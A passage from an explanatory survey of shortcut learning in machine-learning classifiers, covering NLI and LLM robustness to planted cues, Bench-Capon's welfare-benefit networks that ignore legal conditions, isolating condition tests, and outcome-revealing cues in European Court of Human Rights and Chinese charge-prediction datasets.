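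These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the cue and built environments in which its strength varied. Developers who don't know the cue have to hope that its strength varies across the groups in their data, such as years, courts or websites. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which treating MNLI's natural genres as environments brought little benefit. They also froze the encoder and trained a single layer on top of it. A fully fine-tuned network could satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut, but whether it would is an open question.

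### Larger language models

Scale reduces the word-overlap problem but has not eliminated it in the models tested. Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned several larger models in the ordinary way and tested them on HANS. The large version of BERT scored 73.8%, and T5-3B, which has three billion weights, scored 78.9%. If T5-3B got nearly all of the entailed pairs right, as BERT does, it got only about 58% of the non-entailed pairs right. T5-3B scored 51.2% on PAWS, a test of whether sentences with very similar wording mean the same thing.

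Scale helps less with other cues. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 13 billion weights on data with seven kinds of planted cue, ranging from single words to a resemblance to Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style. The larger models were not reliably more robust than the smaller ones, and methods designed to resist shortcuts sometimes helped more than increasing model size. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 3.3 points below BERT's, although RoBERTa had scored far higher on HANS. Extra pre-training had improved RoBERTa's handling of grammar but had not weakened its association between identity and toxicity.

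All of these models learned directly from the biased labels. A large model that classifies texts from a written instruction has not been fine-tuned on them, so it cannot have picked up that dataset's artifacts that way, and the scores above do not apply to it. It may have learned other cues from the human preferences that developers use to shape its answers. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery half of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark that records which of several chatbot answers is preferred. Among questions about safety, answers that refused a request for personal information were far more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. Such a refusal may be good evidence of a better answer. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7, which is harder to defend as good evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any model on these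 cues, so the cues remain possible shortcuts in the data.

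## Welfare benefits: correct decisions from wrong rules

Researchers can catch a text classifier relying on a cue it should ignore, but they can't compare everything it has learned with what it should have learned, because nobody can write down the complete rule that leads from a sentence pair or a tweet to its correct label. They can make that comparison for an invented welfare benefit, because they write the rule first and generate the cases from it. The inputs are tables of numbers and yes-or-no facts, not text.

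In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether a neural network could learn to decide legal cases from past examples alone, and whether examining the network could reveal an acceptable justification for its decisions. He chose an artificial problem because nobody can check a network's rule in an area of law that is not fully understood.

### Six conditions and 64 inputs

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

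1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

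Each applicant was a row of 64 values, of which 12 held the facts that the conditions refer to and 52 were noise. A program generated 2,400 applicants for training, half of them eligible. For each of the six conditions, it made 200 ineligible applicants who failed that condition and filled in their other values at random, so most ineligible applicants failed several conditions.

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new applicants from the same program, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. To test the age condition, he generated applicants aged from 0 to 100 who met all the other conditions. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have awarded the pensioners' benefit even to young children. The network with three layers,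 the least accurate, did respond to age, but its thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. When he varied the distance to the hospital, all three networks gave an output close to 1 at every distance.

### Why ignoring a condition costs so little

Suppose a network applies five conditions perfectly and ignores the one on pension age. It can go wrong only on applicants who meet the other five conditions but were among the 200 generated to fail that one. If each of the other conditions has an even chance of failing at random, about one in 32 (2⁵) of those 200 applicants will meet all five. The network then wrongly approves about six of the 2,400 applicants and reaches 99.7% accuracy.

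A network that also ignores the distance condition could misclassify 400 applicants. One in 16 (2⁴) of them meets the remaining four conditions, so the network would make 25 errors and be about 99% accurate, which is close to what the actual networks achieved. Bench-Capon uses this calculation to explain their accuracy.

The even chance is a simplification. With the ranges of values that later researchers used for the same benefit, a random applicant fails the contributions condition 81% of the time and the capital condition 70% of the time. A classifier that ignores both pension age and distance then makes only about six errors in 2,400 decisions, an accuracy of 99.8%.

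Unlike a classifier that relies on a letterhead, the networks used relevant evidence, namely marriage, residence, savings and contributions. But they left out two other legal conditions, which makes their rule wrong even if it contains no spurious cue. The cause is similar, though. Once four conditions account for nearly all the training labels, only a handful of cases remain from which the network can learn the other two.

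Bench-Capon therefore generated a second training set in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, again with 200 applicants for each condition. The network with three layers never got much above 80% on this set. The other two learned it, and their thresholds for pension age moved to about 45 for women and 50 for men, which is 15 years too low but has the correct five-year gap. The output now also changed with distance, at about 40 miles instead of the correct 50. On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as before retraining, although it had learned a very different rule.

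### A test set for each condition

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. They first measure the model's ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is high enough. They then use knowledge of the law to build a test set for each condition of interest, in which every case meets all the other conditions, and run the model on those sets. They compare this to unit testing in software, where programmers test each component separately on inputs with known answers. The results can also guide retraining on tailored data, such as cases that fail exactly one condition.

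The test set for pension age is small enough to work out by hand. Make every applicant a spouse who is in the UK, has paid enough contributions, has less than £3,000 and lives at a suitable distance. Then combine both sexes with the 20 ages from 5 to 100 in steps of five, which gives 40 combinations. Women qualify at nine of the ages (60, 65 and so on up to 100) and men at eight, so 17 of the 40 combinations are eligible. Steging and colleagues include each combination 1,000 times, with varying values for the other facts, for a total of 40,000 cases. Different rules would score as follows:

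| Rule for pension age | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 17 | 42.5% |
| Approve women from 45 and men from 50 | 34 | 85% |
| Approve everyone from 60 | 39 | 97.5% |
| Approve women from 60 and men from 65 | 40 | 100% |

A rule that ignores sex gets only 60-year-old men wrong. Even a test that isolates one condition can therefore miss an error in part of that condition if few test cases depend on that part. Steging and colleagues also plotted the output against age for each sex, which shows whether the two age thresholds differ.

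They repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software, generating new data and training new networks 50 times. They also tried 50,000 training cases, in case 2,400 had been too few. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" means that ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, and "single" means that they failed exactly one.

| Training data | Mixed test | Single test | Pension age test | Distance test |
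|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Half the cases in the distance test are eligible, so a network that ignores distance and approves everyone scores 50%. The networks trained on 2,400 mixed cases did almost exactly that. Their 72.39% on the single test suggests that they misapplied other conditions too, since a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would score 83.3%. Networks trained on twenty times as many mixed cases did better, but still far worse on both isolating tests than those trained on 2,400 single failures.

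With 2,400 cases, the network with the better rule scored lower on the mixed test, 96.13% against 98.97%. Anyone choosing between the two networks by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that doesn't use distance.

The networks could learn both conditions. Steging and colleagues also created a simpler benefit that depends only on pension age and distance, with no noise inputs. After training on 50,000 mixed cases, networks with two hidden layers scored 99.88% on the pension age test and 98.14% on the distance test. Because this experiment removed the noise and the four easier conditions together, it can't show which had hindered learning. Bench-Capon had found that noise inputs made little difference, which suggests that the other conditions were responsible.

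A similar gap appeared in a real area of law. Under the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage caused by an unlawful act if, among other things, the act is imputable to that person through fault, law or common opinion. Steging and colleagues reduced the rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. After training on 500 cases, a network with three hidden layers scored 98.23% on the ordinary test and 91.45% on the test that isolates imputability. Finding a duty to pay in every case would score 87.5% on the isolating test, because only 16 of its cases lack imputability, so the network must have got most of those 16 wrong. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay, only these 16 fail solely for lack of imputability. A training set with 250 cases without a duty to pay would contain about four of them.

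### What SHAP and LIME miss

An isolating test requires someone to know the conditions. Attribution methods might find a missing condition without that knowledge, but an earlier, similar method gave mixed results. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, from the outcome to the facts, to see which inputs stood out. Being the patient's spouse ranked first, but two noise inputs ranked above sex, and distance and patient type were not among the top twelve.

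Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), repeated the search with SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many slightly altered copies of a case, and that model's weights show how much each input mattered. SHAP did expose the fault in the networks trained on 2,400 mixed cases, where sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential inputs and distance had about as much influence as the noise.

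For the networks trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP gave high scores to patient type and distance and low scores to the noise. Nearly every legally relevant fact ranked near the top, yet the same networks scored only 64.44% on the distance test. Steging and colleagues also checked LIME results on ten cases for each combination of network and training data, and these did not contradict the SHAP results.

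Both methods may have been correct about these networks. A high average score means that an input affects the output, but it doesn't show what rule the network follows. Living 20 miles away should count in favour of an in-patient's spouse and against an out-patient's. A network that gets this right for one kind of patient and wrong for the other still uses distance and patient type heavily. Likewise, a network that sets pension age at 45 may depend on age just as much as one that sets it at 60.

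A low score is also ambiguous. Sex changes the outcome only for people aged 60 to 64, so it has little average influence even in a network that has learned the correct rule. Only someone who knows the law can tell that a low score is harmless for sex but not for distance.

### Generated fair-trial cases

The welfare benefit is fictional, and the researchers could have as much clean training data as they wanted. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested the method on a larger set of rules and with worse data in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023). They used a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts helped build the model, and other researchers have applied it to real judgments. It has 32 factors, which are legally relevant patterns of fact that count for or against an outcome. The factors determine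 five issues, some through intermediate steps, and the verdict is "violation" only if all five issues are true.

The researchers generated 5,000 cases, half of them violations, by setting the factors at random and letting the model supply the verdict. They trained a small network to go straight from the 32 factors to the verdict, and repeated the whole process 100 times. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares correct answers with errors in both directions:

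MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong "violation" answers, and TN and FN are the numbers of correct and wrong "no violation" answers. Guessing scores about zero on average. Always giving the same answer also scores zero, by convention. Steging and colleagues multiply the result by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

The average MCC was 99.49 on ordinary cases. On test sets that isolated one issue each, it was between 99.8 and 100 for issues 1, 2 and 4, which are simple combinations of one or three factors. It was lower for the more complex issues, at 93.09 for issue 3 and 94.94 for issue 5. The researchers then generated 5,000 tailored cases in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. Training on these raised the MCC to 98.34 for issue 3 and 99.08 for issue 5. Unlike with the welfare networks, learning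 the better rule did not reduce performance on ordinary cases, where the MCC rose to 99.90. However, the original fault was much milder than in the welfare networks.

Steging and colleagues varied three properties of the training data, one at a time:

- **Size.** With between 10 and 40,000 training cases, more data improved both the ordinary score and the scores on the isolated issues. Tailored data did better than ordinary data, and its advantage was largest with small training sets, which are typical of legal research.
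- **Inconsistency.** The researchers flipped randomly chosen factors from true to false or the reverse, and left the verdicts unchanged. Tailored data kept its advantage on ordinary cases until about 30% of the factors were wrong, and on the isolated issues until about 40%. Near 50%, both kinds of training failed.
- **Missing facts.** The researchers replaced randomly chosen factors with 0.5, to stand for "unknown". Scores fell as more facts went missing, but tailored data did better at every level short of 100%, where nothing remained to learn from.

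These tests are easier than real records would be. Random errors in individual facts partly cancel out across thousands of cases, whereas a change in how courts interpret an issue would alter many verdicts in the same direction. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that flipping verdicts, or groups of related factors, would be more realistic. They also note that the facts missing from a real case should mostly be ones that don't matter to it. Anyone with the complete rules, as they had, would make better decisions by applying them directly than by training a network.

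### From tables to text

A text classifier can fail in the same way as a model trained on tables. If complaints that lack merit also tend to arrive late and without documents, the classifier can learn to reject the late ones and still get nearly every label right. How common this is depends on who brings cases. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals might usually result from failing only one or two conditions. But that assumes claimants understand the conditions.

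High agreement with a court does not show that a model reasons soundly, even when the model reads real cases and writes out its assessment. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner? (2026)* compared three set-ups on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two agreed with the court in 77% of cases, the same as a rule that always answers "violation", and the third agreed in one more case. Yet human ratings of their reasoning differed markedly.

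With text, the classifier must also find the facts before it can apply any rules. Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (2025), had a language model turn rows of the welfare and Dutch data into written case descriptions. They trained BERT models to recover the facts from the descriptions, and a separate program to learn explicit rules from the recovered facts. On the welfare cases, this system came within 5% of a fine-tuned end-to-end classifier on F1, a score that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. The rule-learning program did much better when given the correct facts, so the system's main weakness was recovering facts from the text. Vasileiadis and colleagues did not test the conditions separately, so the experiment can't show whether either system applied all six. The language model also had access to each case's outcome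 when it wrote the description, so its wording may have revealed the outcome.

When the rules are explicit, tests that isolate a single factor can be written in words. *The Paradox of Robustness (2026)* describes a benchmark of nine decisions under stated rules, such as grade appeals. Some versions change the decisive evidence, while others only add an emotional story or neutral text of the same length.

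Experimenters have less control over real judgments. If they change one fact in a long judgment, they have to change every passage that depends on it, and judges may disagree about what follows from the change. Experimenters can avoid this editing by selecting existing cases, but few may be decided by a single condition. For example, one training set of 500 cases had only four imputability cases.

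Tailored training changes only the selection of cases. The network still receives just the facts and the outcome of each case, with no intermediate labels. Another method tried on the welfare data did add reasons. *Arguments, rules and cases in law (2023)* describes how researchers had an expert explain cases that a rule-learning program had misclassified. After six explanations, the program produced highly accurate rules, with only a slight error in the distance threshold.

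With real text, tailored training and intermediate-label supervision need much the same information. To find cases that were refused because they failed only one condition, someone has to read each judgment and record which conditions were met, which produces intermediate labels. A developer who has these labels can train on them directly and keep the cases that failed for several reasons, which tailored training would discard.

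## Human rights cases: paragraph numbers and stock phrases that reveal the outcome

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It publishes its judgments online, and each one sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs before turning to the law. Many researchers have therefore trained classifiers to read the facts section and predict whether the court found a violation. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found at least 27 about this court.

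Reported scores are high. In 2019, Ilias Chalkidis and two co-authors released a dataset of about 11,000 cases, and a version of BERT built for long documents reached a macro-F1 of 82 on it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for violations and non-violations, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Facts written after the decision

Court staff draft the facts section while a case is under way, but they don't finalise it until the judges have decided. Medvedeva and McBride argue that the final text is therefore no substitute for what a lawyer knows before the decision. The parties give conflicting accounts, witnesses change theirs at the hearing, and a court may have to choose between them. It then keeps only the facts that are relevant under the legal rules it has chosen to apply. A classifier trained on such texts may be recognising how officials write up a violation. Only 12 of the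 171 papers they reviewed used information suitable for predicting a decision in advance.

Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, measured the difference with two descriptions of the same cases. For some complaints, the court sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained classifiers on either these summaries or the facts sections of the later judgments, using cases decided between 2000 and 2018, and tested them on 540 cases from 2019. The best classifier, a hierarchical BERT that encodes each paragraph separately and then combines the results, scored 92 with the facts sections and 64 with the summaries. A simpler classifier that counts sequences of words scored 79 and 65. In tests on cases from 2016, 2017 and 2018, the gap for the hierarchical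 BERT was 16 to 18 points.

Hindsight in the facts sections may cause the gap. The summaries may also contribute because they give only the applicant's side and lack facts that the state supplied later. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, raise this objection and defend the use of judgments, provided that researchers find and remove phrases that reveal the outcome. They trained a linear classifier on three-word phrases from short summaries of UK Employment Tribunal decisions to predict whether each claim succeeded. A language model flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases as revealing the outcome.

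The full classifier had a macro-F1 of 62.27. A classifier that used only the 200 flagged phrases scored 56.07, while doctoral students in employment law who read the same summaries scored roughly 51. Removing the flagged phrases from the test texts lowered the full classifier's score to 60.85, and retraining without them raised it to 61.62. This shows only that other phrases predict the outcome nearly as well, and some of those may reveal it too. It doesn't establish Watson and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier can find genuine legal signals once the revealing phrases are gone. The list of flagged phrases is also rough, since it includes "unauthorised deduction from", which names a type of claim rather than an outcome. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with one legal reviewer 67% of the time and with another 53%.

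### A word and a number that separate the classes

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found much cruder giveaways in the 2019 dataset. Its training set has 3,551 violations and 3,549 non-violations, but 2,608 of the non-violations are inadmissible cases. The court rejected these on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining whether the state had violated the convention.

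In decisions on inadmissible cases, the facts section almost always opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. Full judgments put this information in an earlier procedure section, which takes up the first few paragraph numbers and is left out of the dataset. As a result, the first paragraph number in the text averages 6.1 for violations and 1.8 for non-violations, and the word "represented" occurs in 17% of violations and 68% of non-violations. Predicting "no violation" whenever the text contains "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would be right for about 75% of the training cases.

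The researchers' ordinary classifier, a hierarchical model built on a BERT trained on legal texts, had a macro-F1 of 81.23. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.16. A new classifier trained on texts without numbers scored 82.67. The first classifier had relied heavily on the numbers, although the texts contained enough other information to do just as well. Part of the drop may have occurred because the edited texts were unusual. Some inadmissible cases are too short to have paragraph numbers, so the classifier may have associated the absence of numbers with non-violation.

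Santosh and colleagues also found that inserting "represented" into the facts of a violation case could flip the prediction. This example is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the word, but they don't report how often the insertion changed the prediction.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) later found that the labels were even less reliable. Only 652 of the 3,549 non-violations in the training set were real, as were 382 of the 1,024 in the test set. The others included inadmissible cases and violations that were mislabeled because the wording of the court's conclusion didn't match the keywords used to assign labels. A high score on this dataset therefore mainly shows that a classifier can distinguish two kinds of document.

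The same problem may have inflated the score of 92 in the comparison with pre-decision summaries. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations, and their hierarchical BERT read only the first eight paragraphs of each text, among which the standard sentence appears. The simpler classifier read the whole text and did worse.

Their odd results for 2020 fit this explanation. The hierarchical BERT scored lower on that year's facts sections (56) than on the summaries (60). It recognised 92% of the non-violations but only 38% of the violations. This could happen if full judgments had started to resemble inadmissibility decisions, but Medvedeva and colleagues report that the format had not changed, and they left the result unexplained.

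### Removing cues from the encoder

The remedy that Santosh and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. They delete the paragraph numbers from all texts.
2. They train small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. Each tree asks at most three questions in a row, so it has room only for highly predictive words. They collect these words, delete them from the texts and train new trees, repeating this for several rounds. A statistical filter discards words that are too rare.
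3. A lawyer who specialises in the court marks which of the collected words are legally irrelevant.
4. They train the full classifier so that other networks can't recover three things from its encoder's vector: which irrelevant words the text contains, which state the complaint is against, and how long the text is.

For the violation task, the lawyer marked eight words as irrelevant: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of them probably come from the standard opening.

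The fourth step uses adversarial training. Let *F* be the encoder, *C* the final classification layer, *x* the text and *y* the correct outcome. For each cue *k*, an extra network *D*ₖ, called a discriminator, tries to predict the value of the cue, *y*ₖ, from the vector *F*(*x*). Training has two goals:

each discriminator minimises: loss(*D*ₖ(*F*(*x*)), *y*ₖ)

the encoder and final layer minimise: loss(*C*(*F*(*x*)), *y*) − sum over *k* of λₖ × loss(*D*ₖ(*F*(*x*)), *y*ₖ)

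The second line subtracts an auxiliary head's loss instead of adding it, so the encoder lowers its own loss by making the cues hard to extract.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and each discriminator makes it possible to train for both goals in one round. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass, but multiplies the gradient by −λₖ on the backward pass, when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's weights to help it find the cue and the encoder's weights to hide it.

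The method penalises the encoder for expressing the outcome, even when the encoder derives it entirely from the right evidence, because the outcome helps a discriminator predict any cue that correlates with it. If the vector reveals nothing, the discriminator does best by predicting the overall rate of "represented", 42.5%, for every text, with an average loss of 0.68. If the vector reveals only the outcome, the discriminator can predict 17% for violations and 68% for non-violations, which lowers its average loss to 0.54. Santosh and colleagues don't report how much the discriminators could still recover after training, so it is unclear how completely the cues were removed.

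Judging words one at a time can also remove good evidence. The lawyer counted a word as relevant only if it could be part of legal reasoning by itself. "Religious" failed this test because restrictions on religion can fall under several articles of the convention. The list of irrelevant words for predicting which articles the court found violated includes "arrested" and "detained", although Article 5 protects the right to liberty.

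### Agreement with passages marked by lawyers

Santosh and colleagues tested whether the remedy made the classifier focus more on paragraphs that lawyers had marked as relevant. They used integrated gradients to score each word, then combined these scores into a length-adjusted score for each paragraph. If a lawyer had marked ten paragraphs in a case, for example, they calculated the percentage of the classifier's ten highest-scoring paragraphs that the lawyer had also marked. Choosing paragraphs at random does fairly well on this measure, because the expected score in each case is the percentage of all its paragraphs that the lawyer marked.

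They ran this test on four tasks. Task J is the original violation task. The other three use LexGLUE, a newer collection that contains only admissible cases. In task A, the classifier predicts which articles of the convention the court found violated, and in task B, it predicts which articles the applicant invoked. "A given B" is task A with the list of invoked articles added to the classifier's input.

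| Task | Random choice | Ordinary training | Numbers removed | Full method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, validation set | 38.67 | 39.04 | 41.81 | 44.42 | 0.164 |
| J, test set | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 | 0.013 |
| B | 36.65 | 39.07 | 41.47 | 44.84 | 0.031 |
| A | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 | 0.008 |
| A given B | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 | 0.071 |

The p-values compare the full method with the classifier trained on texts without numbers, so they test what the later steps add. Three of the five are below the usual threshold of 0.05. With a simple correction for running five tests, the threshold becomes 0.01 and only task A passes. The three LexGLUE tasks also share the same annotated cases, so their results aren't independent. Still, a small real effect is likely, because agreement rose in every row, and hiding only the words, only the state or only the length also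 raised it on every task.

The paper's description of the data lists 25 annotated validation cases and 25 annotated test cases for task J, but its discussion of the results mentions 50 in each set. The sampling procedure supports the lower figure. For each set, the researchers drew two cases for each of ten articles, one with the word "represented" and one without, and added five inadmissible cases, for a total of 25.

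This sample probably makes the method look better than it is. Half of its violation cases contain "represented", compared with 17% of violations in the training data, so the word is misleading in an unusually large share of its cases. A second problem is that the same lawyer marked these passages and chose the words to hide. The LexGLUE results avoid this second problem because their passages come from 50 cases annotated for an earlier project.

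The remedy had little effect on prediction. Compared with ordinary training, the full method changed macro-F1 from 81.23 to 81.53 on task J, from 68.42 to 66.75 on B, from 58.80 to 58.06 on A and from 68.23 to 69.26 on A given B. But a classifier can do well on the LexGLUE tasks largely by recognising the topic. In the training data, applicants invoke Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of cases, and the court finds it violated in 85% of those. The researchers therefore also calculated a stricter score, which counts a case as a negative example for an article only if the applicant invoked that article and the court found no violation. The full method lowered this score from 55.30 to 53.74 on task A and raised it from 58.95 to 60.58 on A given B.

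### What agreement below 50% means

On the test cases for task J, the classifier from ordinary training had a macro-F1 of 81, but its agreement with the lawyer was only 1.5 points above chance. The full method closed about 9% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. On task A it closed about 15%, compared with 5% for ordinary training. So, according to integrated gradients, the lawyers had left unmarked most of the paragraphs with the greatest influence on the improved classifiers.

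Perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard, because lawyers disagree too. For Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases and highlighted the words relevant to each article that the applicant had invoked, 76 combinations of case and article in all. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

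Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two specialists' agreement with each other averaged 0.24. Six classifiers' agreement with each specialist averaged between 0.09 and 0.12, at most half as much. These figures measure agreement on words, so they don't give a ceiling for the paragraph scores above, but they suggest that disagreement among lawyers explains only part of the classifiers' poor results.

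Some of the lawyers' disagreement came from unclear instructions. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.09 when the court's database had omitted the allegation, and 0.28 otherwise. It was also lower for Article 6, which covers several distinct rights, because the lawyers didn't know which ones the applicant had invoked. Better instructions might therefore raise agreement.

Xu and colleagues also found that better prediction does not always improve agreement. Three of the six classifiers received the text of the convention's articles as well as the facts. This raised their score on the stricter measure from about 58 to 61 but raised kappa by less than 0.005.

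### Selecting the right paragraphs

Hiding a bad cue gives the encoder no information about what to use instead. The classifier that Santosh and colleagues trained without paragraph numbers scored as well as before, but it still focused on many of the words that the decision trees had picked out. On task B, the trees lost little accuracy after several rounds of deleting words, because they could use other words about the same topics. The researchers suspect that even the full method shifted some of the classifier's focus to spurious cues that nobody had identified. The full method's small gains in agreement suggest that removing bad cues can help a model find better ones, but most of the classifier's focus either moved to something other than better cues or did not move.

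Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, had tried to train a classifier directly to use the right evidence when predicting which articles the applicant had invoked. The network gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, discards those that score 0.5 or less, and predicts the articles from the rest. In one version, the highlights were the paragraphs that the court cites in its own reasoning. A program can find these by searching for phrases such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4", so collecting them takes almost no manual work. As in other highlight supervision, the loss penalized differences between the network's selection and the highlights.

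Other versions used no highlights. The simplest penalised the network for selecting much more or less than 30% of the paragraphs. The best one also penalised it when the selected paragraphs led to predictions no better than those from a random selection.

A lawyer marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases, and the researchers calculated agreement with those marks in the way that Santosh and colleagues later adopted. Random selection scored 35.1. The version with only the 30% target scored 51.9, the version with the random comparison 53.6, and the version trained on cited paragraphs 51.4. Scores for the last version had a standard deviation of 6.7 between runs, so the differences among the three versions are too small to rank them. Training on cited paragraphs brought no measurable benefit over limiting how much the network could select.

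This is weak evidence against highlights in general, because the court's citations made poor highlights. The lawyer found that they missed relevant facts and included others cited only for technical reasons. Citations also come from the judgment, so they share the facts section's hindsight problem. Even a perfect highlight would show only where the evidence is, whereas the legal factors that other researchers have annotated in this court's cases show what it proves.

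All these versions agreed with the lawyer more than the model from Santosh and colleagues did, which had an agreement score of 44.84 on the same prediction task. The comparison is loose, because one project measured which paragraphs the network selected and the other estimated the paragraphs' influence afterwards. But it suggests that forcing a network to select its evidence may improve agreement more than hiding bad cues does.

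Selection doesn't guarantee that the decision rests on the selected paragraphs alone. The network mixes information between paragraphs before it selects any, so a selected paragraph's vector can contain information from a discarded one. Even when given only the discarded paragraphs, the best version had an F1 of 55.9, compared with 70.5 for the selected paragraphs and 30.8 for random guessing. The researchers also found selections that made no legal sense. The networks treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a complaint of torture, even when the text contained no concrete evidence of it.

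Recent language models can find the paragraphs that the court cites but have trouble leaving out the rest. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of freedom-of-expression cases. It cited 81% to 86% of the facts-section paragraphs that the court had relied on, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the court's 13.

Cleaner data hasn't solved the problem either. Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset without inadmissible cases and trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 77. They used two methods to extract the snippets of text that best explained its predictions, and a lawyer judged the snippets for ten violation cases. In nine of the ten, one method's snippets neither supported a finding of violation nor were enough to establish one. The same was true of the other method's snippets in seven cases, although that method had scored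 best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Many of the snippets were meaningless fragments. In a Russian case about a flat, one method extracted 25 snippets, 14 of which contain a paragraph number, as in "family . 12 . on 15". The extraction method may be responsible, since its snippets had a fixed minimum length and could cut across sentences. Deleting the numbers from the test cases, as Santosh and colleagues did, would show whether this classifier relies on them too.

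## Criminal charges: predicting legal attributes alongside the charge

The definition of each criminal charge lists the facts a prosecutor must prove, and these facts can serve as intermediate labels. Suppose a defendant breaks into a dormitory, steals valuables and attacks the person who catches him. The attack makes the charge robbery rather than theft. In *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network on Chinese cases to predict the charge and, through an auxiliary head, ten attributes of this kind, such as violence.

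### Ten attributes for 149 charges

Chinese courts publish their judgments in a standard layout, so a short program can separate the facts from the charge the defendant was convicted of. Hu and colleagues collected about 400,000 cases, left out judgments with more than one charge, and made three training sets of 61,589, 153,521 and 306,900 cases, each covering the same 149 charges. The ten most common charges account for 78.1% of cases and the 50 rarest for less than 0.5%, so a classifier can be accurate overall without ever predicting dozens of the charges.

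To choose the attributes, the researchers trained an ordinary network and listed the pairs of charges it confused. Three master's students in criminal law then defined ten attributes that separate these pairs: profit purpose, buying and selling, death, violence, involvement of a state organ, public place, illegal possession, physical injury, intent, and whether the crime happened during production. They marked each charge "yes", "no" or "NA" for each attribute. Manslaughter, for example, is "yes" for death, "no" for intent and "NA" for state organ, because it may or may not involve one. All 1,490 entries took less than ten hours.

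Each case then inherited the attributes of its charge. This saved a lot of annotation work, but it is also the main weakness of the labels, because two robberies always have the same ones, whatever happened in them. The only attributes that can differ between cases with the same charge are those marked "NA", which training skips. So the attribute labels add no information about an individual case beyond its charge. They do add information about how charges resemble one another, for instance that robbery and intentional injury both involve violence.

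### The network and its gains

The encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector for each word. The rest works in three steps:

1. The network makes a general vector, *e*, by taking the highest value in each dimension across all the words.
2. For each attribute *i*, it learns attention weights over the words and uses them to average the word vectors into an attribute vector, *g*ᵢ. A small output layer predicts "yes" or "no" from *g*ᵢ.
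3. The charge layer receives *e* joined to the average of the ten attribute vectors, and gives each of the 149 charges a probability.

The loss is the usual weighted sum for an auxiliary head, with the weight on the attributes set to 1. Unlike in a plain auxiliary-head design, the charge layer receives the vectors from which the network predicts the attributes, though not the predictions themselves. It also receives *e*, so it can predict the charge without using the attribute vectors.

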